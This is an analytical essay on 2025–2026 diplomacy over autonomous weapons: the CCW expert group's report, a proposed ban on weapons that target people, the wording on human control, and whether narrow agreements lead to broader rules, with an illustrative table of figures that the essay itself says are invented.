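On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, cite a New York Times report that the attackers had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that AI chose the exact point to hit as the drone approached, probably propane tanks it had learned to recognise. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have covered this attack, because the AI targeted an object.

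The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. That might have ruled out a strike on a petrol station, which is at most a military objective because of how an army uses it. The ICRC proposed the limit because an object's use can change quickly. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. This provision is separate from the ban on targeting people, so states that adopted only the ban would not be bound by the limit.

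The drone might not count as an autonomous weapon, because the GGE's definition of September 2026 leaves out weapons whose target a person has already chosen. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If the attackers choose only a category and the weapon picks objects within it, the weapon still falls under the definition. The drone's status therefore depends on whether its target was the petrol station, which people chose, or the tanks, which the software chose.

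The table applies the three tests to 100 autonomous attacks. The numbers of each kind are invented.

| Kind of attack | Number | Primary purpose (German army) | What sets it off (Red Cross) | Likely deaths (effects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone built to find people | 20 | Banned, if lethal | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that can find people or vehicles, set to find people | 15 | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
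| Munition that finds crewed trucks | 35 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Munition that homes in on staffed radars | 10 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Interceptor that shoots down missiles and uncrewed drones | 20 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Attacks still allowed** | **100** | **80** | **65** | **20** |

The effects test covers the most attacks, but it would be the hardest to win agreement on because it would also outlaw many attacks that armies now regard as ordinary. The other two tests differ on drones that can switch between targeting people and targeting vehicles, which may become the most common kind. On this point the GGE's definition is closer to the Red Cross test. The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

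If states adopted only the ban proposed by the Red Cross, 65 of the 100 attacks would still be covered only by existing law, and that number would rise if commanders used the banned drones against trucks instead of people. Under a wider treaty, those 65 attacks would have to meet human control requirements.

### The missing clause in the rolling text

The GGE's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revisions in March, May and September 2025. More revisions followed in December 2025 and June 2026.

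The December 2025 version, which the GGE on LAWS described as provisional consensus, prohibited weapons that cannot be used lawfully, the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. It did not ban targeting people, but it recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects". The ICRC cited that line, and one from May 2025, as precedents for its own proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. The draft final report that the chair circulated in July 2026 no longer included the restriction.

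Some participants kept asking for the ban. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers raised it in January, when the chair consulted organisations and states outside the CCW. When the final session opened on 31 August, Sri Lanka asked for an "explicit unconditional ban" to prevent what it called digital dehumanization. But the two largest groups of states to speak, 47 states represented by Brazil and the African parties represented by Algeria, did not ask for it. Both wanted to keep the existing draft and start negotiating from it. The African group added that the rules should not constrain technologies that states lawfully need for their defence.

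The report the GGE adopted by consensus on 4 September contains no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The meeting records do not identify any government that specifically opposed this ban. Russia's general opposition to new restrictions would rule it out. Other reluctant governments did not have to state a view, because the chair's drafts never included the ban.

Governments that supported the ban also seem to have cared less about it than about other provisions. At the preparatory meeting a week later, according to a United Nations transcript, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway listed provisions they regretted losing from the text, including legal reviews of modified weapons, human authorisation of changes to a weapon's mission, and requirements that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. None of the four mentioned a ban on targeting people. The ICRC did, as one of the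 issues that negotiators still had to settle.

The GGE dropped even the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, which Brazil regarded as already part of humanitarian law. If states could not reach consensus on keeping a rule that restated existing law, they had very little chance of reaching it on a new prohibition.

### The wording on human control

The final report requires some form of human control, but the states that adopted it changed the wording. The December 2025 text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that the US wording would not protect civilians. The version adopted in September uses "control and human judgment".

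The new word order matters because "human" now describes only "judgement". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text explains that humans exercise the control. Britain's delegate favoured the change, arguing that people exercise judgement, while states put measures in place to control their weapons. Italy noted that the report allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye recorded its understanding that nobody has to control a weapon directly and constantly in every phase of its use.

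These readings are generous, and the report gives little guidance that would rule them out. The ICRC welcomed the report's statement that people must keep control and judgement over the use of force, but complained that it mostly restates general principles instead of setting out what the people who develop and use these weapons should do.

By September 2026 states therefore had a weak text on human control over autonomous weapons in general and nothing on the narrow ban. Supporters of small steps usually expect the narrow agreement to come first, but the ban's strongest advocates accepted the reverse order. In August, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to negotiate on the GGE's draft and add the ban during the negotiations. The ICRC gave the same advice after the text had been weakened. They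 had a practical reason, since 66 of the CCW's parties had already said they were ready to negotiate from that draft, and no comparable group had formed around a separate ban.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

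At the UN talks, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so governments agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Under the mandate, a group of governmental experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. It could be a binding protocol.

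Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee. The figure in Geneva may have been lower, at about 100, because the CCW has only 128 parties and many of the states that voted in New York had no say there, rather than because governments changed their minds. In November 2025, 156 states had backed a milder General Assembly resolution.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference both called the mandate a "significant achievement", and Nakamitsu said a binding instrument was still possible. According to Anews, the ICRC thought governments had missed an opportunity and again asked them to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Since officials have reason to praise a conference they run and campaigners have reason to keep up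 the pressure, comparing the mandate's wording with that of earlier ones is a better way to judge how much progress it made.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the previous Review Conference gave experts ten days to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. In 2023 governments asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument, and they have now asked for the instrument itself. Each mandate went further than the last, but it took five years to move from considering proposals to developing a text, and that text may not bind anyone.

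Supporters of a treaty had a way around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that, under Article 8 of the CCW, any state can propose a protocol, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. Panama also raised this option in September. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate by consensus from the GGE's draft would have been just enough, but some may not have been willing to go ahead over American and Russian objections.

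### The four signs applied to the mandate

The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons generally and is not narrow in the sense of covering one class of target. But it is a limited commitment that could still lead to a general rule or delay one, so the same four signs are worth checking.

Governments have promised to continue the talks in a specified forum and produce a text by 2028. That promise is more precise than the follow-on clauses in the 1963 test ban or the biological weapons treaty, but it does not commit them to a treaty. If the experts cannot agree on the text's legal status, governments could easily decide by consensus to extend the talks again.

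The instrument will probably reuse the GGE's language, including "control and human judgment" and the exclusion for weapons whose target a person has chosen. The GGE's report does not include the phrase about the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which the Red Cross adapted from the landmine treaties. Its supporters will have to persuade 128 governments to add it to the instrument.

Some governments have already used the September report to resist other steps. That month, India warned against "parallel mandates" or a parallel set of rules, and Israel cited the report as the latest proof that the CCW, where one state can block a decision, was the right forum. Türkiye went further and insisted that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Most of these governments already preferred the CCW before the report, although they now seem to be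 using it to limit further rules. South Africa, which wants negotiations on autonomous weapons, also opposed moving them out of the CCW.

It is too early to tell whether attention has fallen. In September the United States asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, and for subgroups on legal and technical questions. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days if the new mandate merely repeated the old one. More meeting days would not necessarily mean that a general rule was closer, because the United States wanted to spend much of the time clarifying how existing law applies.

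### Whether major military powers would accept the ban

No major power has had to vote on a ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people, so its chances of adoption must be judged by what those powers would give up.

The ban would not cover some of the autonomous weapons that armed forces value most, because they attack objects. Ships use automatic guns against incoming missiles, and several armies have munitions that search for radars. Governments may also want to stop their enemies from getting autonomous weapons that hunt people. Like the Red Cross, the UN human rights office warned before the conference that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could restrict who makes and sells the weapons.

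The war in Ukraine has made the ban a bigger military sacrifice than it looked in 2019. Small drones there pursue individual soldiers as well as vehicles. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack without the pilot has an advantage. An army that gave up this capability against soldiers on foot would lose something its enemy uses every day, and it could not tell from outside whether the enemy had removed the capability from its software.

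The GGE's definition could reduce that drawback. If a pilot picks out one soldier and the drone completes the attack after losing its signal, the weapon may fall outside the definition because a person chose the specific target. A ban that used this definition would then apply mainly to drones that autonomously search for people. Armies would accept such a ban more easily, but it would give soldiers less protection.

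Individual governments' positions are not encouraging either. The United States has objected even to the phrase "human control". Varella also describes its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which does not allow its model to be used in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change its terms, and when the company refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then reached an agreement whose reported wording bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the United States denies that humanitarian law requires human control, most of that limit depends on a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. The dispute with Anthropic covered all autonomous weapons, not only those that target people, but it would be odd for a government to fight a supplier for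 the freedom to use them without human oversight and then give up part of that freedom in a treaty.

China might accept some form of the ban, but probably not the Red Cross version, which would prohibit developing these weapons as well as using them. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed China among the countries that wanted new law, though China wanted it to cover only use. India worries that a ban would stigmatise new technology. Russia rejects any new prohibitions.

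The United States and Russia therefore seem unlikely to sign a ban before 2028 while drone warfare continues at its present intensity. If they did, they would probably want something like the German army's 2019 version, limited to weapons built mainly to kill people. In the invented example above, that version would still allow 80 of the 100 attacks, including those by any drone that can also look for trucks.

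## What diplomats, campaigners and analysts expect from narrow agreements

No treaty bans autonomous weapons that target people, so diplomats must decide whether they want one based on what they expect it to lead to. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), asked some of them about this for *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They drew on confidential interviews with officials from all five of the UN's regional groups and people from non-governmental organisations, as well as policy documents and official statements.

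### A split among the people in the room

Interviewees disagreed about whether to judge an agreement on its own merits or as one step in a long process. Some would reject an agreement they thought too modest or too narrow. One said a ban on "non-existent" autonomous weapons would be unacceptable. Others held that "something is better than nothing". They thought that even an unenforceable declaration can influence what states do and that later negotiators can build on it.

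Blanchard and Goussac offer their own tentative explanation for the refusals. Those who refuse may fear that the chances to develop the law are disappearing, or that states with modest ambitions will use any output, however weak, to claim that they have done their duty. Blanchard's opinion article, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, says without hedging that policymakers see narrow efforts as likely to close off later ones.

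Several interviewees warned that governments sometimes treat political declarations as "endpoints rather than stepping stones" and wanted a clear path beyond any declaration. A number of officials said their governments had stayed out of certain initiatives outside the UN because they did not want these to substitute for the UN's role. Staying away from a summit means giving up a say in its text, so these governments seem to have taken seriously the risk that such agreements become the most that states will accept.

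The passage on the split covers both agreements that apply to little and agreements that are not binding, so the split is not exactly about narrow agreements in the sense of a rule for one use or one class of target. A diplomat who would welcome a non-binding declaration on all autonomous weapons might still refuse a binding ban on a few of them. Some interviewees worried specifically about narrow coverage. They feared that rules made too early would miss the most common uses, and suggested that close-in weapon support might turn out to be more common than attacks on people.

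Blanchard and Goussac also do not say how many people they interviewed, how they chose them, when they spoke to them, or how many took each side, so "some" could mean a few interviewees or half of them. Readers cannot check whether the split follows regions, or whether foreign and defence ministries fall on different sides.

Interviewees also had reasons not to be fully candid. An official who wants a full treaty gains if other governments believe hers will never settle for less. Confidentiality removes the need to please the public, but her answers can still influence her counterparts in Geneva, who read SIPRI's reports. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the study, and one of its recommendations is to build on the GGE's rolling text, which a Dutch ambassador was then drafting. The advice may still be right, since Stop Killer Robots gave much the same advice a year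 later.

### Proposals to begin narrowly

Analysts who write under their own names are easier to assess because they have to give reasons. Paul Scharre of CNAS thinks that attempts to ban autonomous weapons outright are probably futile because their military value is too great. Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, proposed five measures instead:

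- a minimum standard of human involvement in decisions to kill
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- shared methods for testing military AI
- an agreement among nuclear powers on strict human control of nuclear weapons
- rules of the road for autonomous drones, modelled on a 1972 agreement that reduced incidents between the American and Soviet navies

The first of the five measures in Scharre's article is a general human control rule, although people often cite the article as a case for small steps. The rule would require a person to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful before authorising it. Scharre proposes that states could adopt it as law or as a political declaration. They could pursue the five measures together or separately, in different forums and at different speeds. He doesn't argue that the narrow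 measures would lead to the general rule.

He argues for the ban on targeting people because software would struggle to tell a fighter from a farmer guarding his land, or a real surrender from a fake one, and because the harm such weapons could do "far exceeds their military value". The claim about military value is hard to reconcile with his own description of small drones being used against soldiers in Ukraine.

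In *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), the philosopher Maciej Zając rejects a general ban on autonomous weapons and lists six "low hanging fruit" measures that he expects nearly every state to accept.

| Proposed norm | Zając's reason |
|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons with nuclear or comparable warheads | It would risk human survival, and nobody would gain |
| Moratorium on automating higher levels of command | It limits the firepower that one machine controls, and few armies want to automate these posts |
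| Moratorium on targeting people | Equipment is easier to identify lawfully, and attacking it brings most of the military advantage |
| Moratorium on very small autonomous weapons | Attackers could smuggle them and kill large numbers of people without warning |
| Moratorium on weapons that learn during combat | They could develop behaviour that nobody has tested for legality |
| Ban on possession by non-state groups | Terrorists can already build crude versions from parts on sale to anyone |

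He prefers renewable moratoria to permanent bans in most cases because nobody knows whether software will one day be able to obey the law of war. His main argument is moral. He argues that campaigners who refuse these measures unless they also get a wider ban are holding the most urgent protections "hostage", and that an unregulated arms race would cause far more suffering than restricted use against tanks and warships.

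There is little sign that campaigners are blocking the six norms, which weakens that argument. Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross both ask for a ban on targeting people as part of a wider treaty. The obstacle has been governments that reject any new prohibition. Zając also expected even North Korea to be willing to renounce autonomous nuclear weapons. Three years later, North Korea, the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command. The resolution went further than his proposed ban, but the vote suggests that "easy" measures become harder once governments have to accept a text written by someone else.

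The nuclear proposals are the narrowest. In the *Lawfare* article *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, Greene (2023) called for the five permanent members of the Security Council to lead talks on a treaty banning research on and development of AI-enabled nuclear weapons that can fire without a person fully in control. He would begin with talks among the United States, Russia and China. He thinks promises like the one the United States made in 2022 are a good start but last only while circumstances favor them. He imagines a 2050 in which Russia and China automate part of their arsenals and Washington abandons its promise in response.

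Greene's precedents are the nuclear test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which rivals negotiated despite deep distrust. They show that hostile powers can agree on something narrow, but the test ban gives less support to the hope that a wider treaty will soon follow. A ban on research would also be much harder to check than a ban on atmospheric explosions, because inspectors would need to see the software inside nuclear command systems.

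More recent versions require less at the start. Kimball wants the main nuclear-armed states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A 2026 Rome declaration by Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts called for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, confidence-building measures such as hotlines and launch notifications could go ahead while states negotiate and could "help establish the practices on which a future agreement could rest". This is a stepping-stone claim, but the future agreement it refers to is a nuclear one.

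### The case for a general obligation

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that states should agree on a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. He thinks the GGE went wrong at the beginning by trying to define and restrict a category of weapon. He and Rosert argued in 2020 that autonomy is a function, not a kind of weapon, so he wants states to regulate the relationship between people and machines.

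He proposes that states first agree on shared wording for the principle of human control, then exchange case studies of particular weapons and operations. Finally, they would write a scheme in which the control required depends on the weapon, the type of target, the surroundings and the length of the mission. The scheme would also set minimum design standards for the controls.

In 2021 Sauer expected the CCW to produce no more than "soft law", such as a declaration or a catalogue of good practice, and the non-binding elements of September 2026 are consistent with that so far. He would start with something general and weak and strengthen it later, whereas Greene would start with something narrow and binding. Both plans are gradual and depend on governments continuing after a modest start.

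A ban limited to targeting people would address one of Sauer's two main concerns much better than the other. The first is that machines fighting at machine speed could escalate a crisis before anyone could stop them, as in a RAND Corporation wargame where forces on "full auto" accidentally escalated a conflict. The ban would not help much with this, because weapons that attack ships and radars could cause such escalation without searching for human shapes. The second is human dignity, which he thinks an algorithm violates when it decides to kill. The ban would meet much of that objection, though an algorithm could still decide to attack a vehicle with a crew inside.

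The polling he cites makes the dignity argument awkward for supporters of a general rule. In surveys commissioned by the campaign against killer robots, opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2018, and the main reason people gave was moral discomfort at letting machines decide who dies. If that discomfort drives the opposition, the wider campaign could lose much of its public appeal once it wins a ban on targeting people.

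### The view that existing law is enough

Several governments think neither a narrow nor a general agreement is necessary. In a 2019 working paper that Sauer quotes, Russia argued that "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" could address the concerns. Scharre attributes the same view to the United States. These governments argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon, so an attack that breaks it is illegal whether a person or a machine chose the target.

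In 2022 Britain proposed an alternative, a document explaining how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees thought such guidance could be useful to military lawyers but doubted that it would have much influence on anyone else. Some worried that it would reflect only the practice of rich countries.

Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, replies that the drafters of humanitarian law had human-controlled weapons in mind, and that autonomous systems make it unclear which commander is responsible for an unlawful attack. The governments could answer that a commander who launches a weapon is responsible for its foreseeable effects. A human control rule would settle how much the commander must know about the weapon and how closely she must confine it.

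### The ceiling argument

The fears that Blanchard and Goussac attribute to some interviewees, and that Article 36 had raised about a ban on targeting people in 2019, can be set out as an argument:

1. Few chances remain to make law on autonomous weapons.
2. Reluctant governments will treat any agreement as permission to stop.
3. A broader agreement is attainable now.
4. Therefore a narrow agreement would use up a chance that could have produced the general rule.

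Evidence suggests that chances to reach agreements are scarce. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of only two such agreements from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil's ambassador complained after the November conference in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

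However, the Uppsala figures cover only treaties with independent verification, so they exclude the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A rule on human control might well have no inspectors either. The rarity of verified treaties is also not a reason to wait. Scharre thinks the time for regulating autonomous weapons is running out fast, and concludes that states should accept whatever agreements they can get.

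A narrow agreement may lead governments to stop seeking a general rule. In 2019 Germany's foreign ministry described the GGE's eleven guiding principles, which mostly restate existing duties, as "politically binding regulation". If governments can oversell a list of principles, they can certainly oversell a treaty. But Germany did not stop, and it later backed the two-tier approach. The United States and Russia resist new law whether or not they have a narrow agreement to point to. The premise is therefore probably true of some governments for some time, and it matters most for those that would accept a general rule but would not push for one.

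Whether a broader agreement can be reached depends on which states have to join it. A large majority of states voted for negotiations in October 2026, but the Geneva conference could not agree to begin them. Many of SIPRI's interviewees thought it essential to have the support of states likely to build these weapons. Some others did not want a few military powers to have so much influence over the law of war, given their poor record of obeying it. Even some people working on a treaty expected it to take another decade.

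A few interviewees preferred to follow the approach behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which like-minded states negotiated without the nuclear powers. Others regretted how hastily states had drafted that treaty. Most interviewees thought a process outside the UN was unlikely or undesirable until every option inside the UN had failed.

The premises about scarcity and attainability also conflict. Law has become rare largely because the great powers distrust one another, and the same distrust makes a general rule that includes them unattainable. The argument works only if the broader agreement is among willing states. Those states would be the least likely to relax their efforts after a narrow agreement, but they would need undecided governments to join them, and a ban on targeting people would give those governments a respectable reason to stay out.

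### The stepping-stone argument

Supporters of small steps rarely spell out why a general rule would follow. Their argument needs something like this:

1. Governments will accept a narrow agreement before they accept a general one.
2. Carrying it out will give them methods, habits or trust that they did not have.
3. These will make a general human control rule easier to accept.
4. Therefore a narrow agreement makes the general rule likelier or earlier.

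The nuclear promises support the claim that narrow agreements come first. Scharre called human control over nuclear weapons "an easy starting point" in February 2024, and within nine months China had joined the United States in affirming it. A retrospective in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, called this "a valuable first step" but said much work remained. The ban on targeting people, however, has made less progress than the general language on control, which suggests that a narrow measure comes first only when powerful states give up little by agreeing to it.

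Gains from a modest agreement can also be lost. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert reports that more than 60 countries signed the Seoul REAIM text, but only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the next one, which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. Hiebert still wants middle powers to write a code of conduct and preserve it until the military powers see its value, in effect starting with a general agreement among a few states.

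The European Leadership Network's claim about building practices is reasonable, because launch notifications and hotlines give officers regular work with their counterparts, which a one-sentence promise does not. States may learn as much from talks as from agreements. Some of SIPRI's interviewees thought the GGE's discussions had changed national positions on developing and using autonomous weapons before the group had agreed on any instrument.

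The claim that narrow agreements lead to a general rule has the least support. Decisions about which target profiles represent people would carry over to a scheme like Sauer's, in which the type of target helps determine the required level of control. Experience with nuclear command would help less with a drone crew's control screen or with limits on how long a munition may search. Scharre hopes that agreement on autonomous weapons will prepare states to cooperate on more dangerous AI, and Greene hopes to restore a patchwork of nuclear treaties, but neither claims that narrow agreements lead to a general human control rule. Their articles give good reasons to want the narrow measures for their own sake, but they are weak evidence that anything broader would follow.

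### What governments did when the text was weak

People's interview answers can be compared with what their governments later did. If many governments truly found modest outputs unacceptable, any one of them could have blocked the GGE's weakened report in September 2026. None did, and in November they again let consensus stand.

The report's acceptance suggests that few governments insist on a full treaty, or that some were stating a negotiating position when they spoke to SIPRI. But blocking the report might have ended the talks with nothing to build on, so even a government that feared narrow rules would become the limit of regulation could have judged acceptance the smaller risk. Governments may also have found the report tolerable because it fed into further talks, whereas a finished treaty limited to targeting people need not lead to any.
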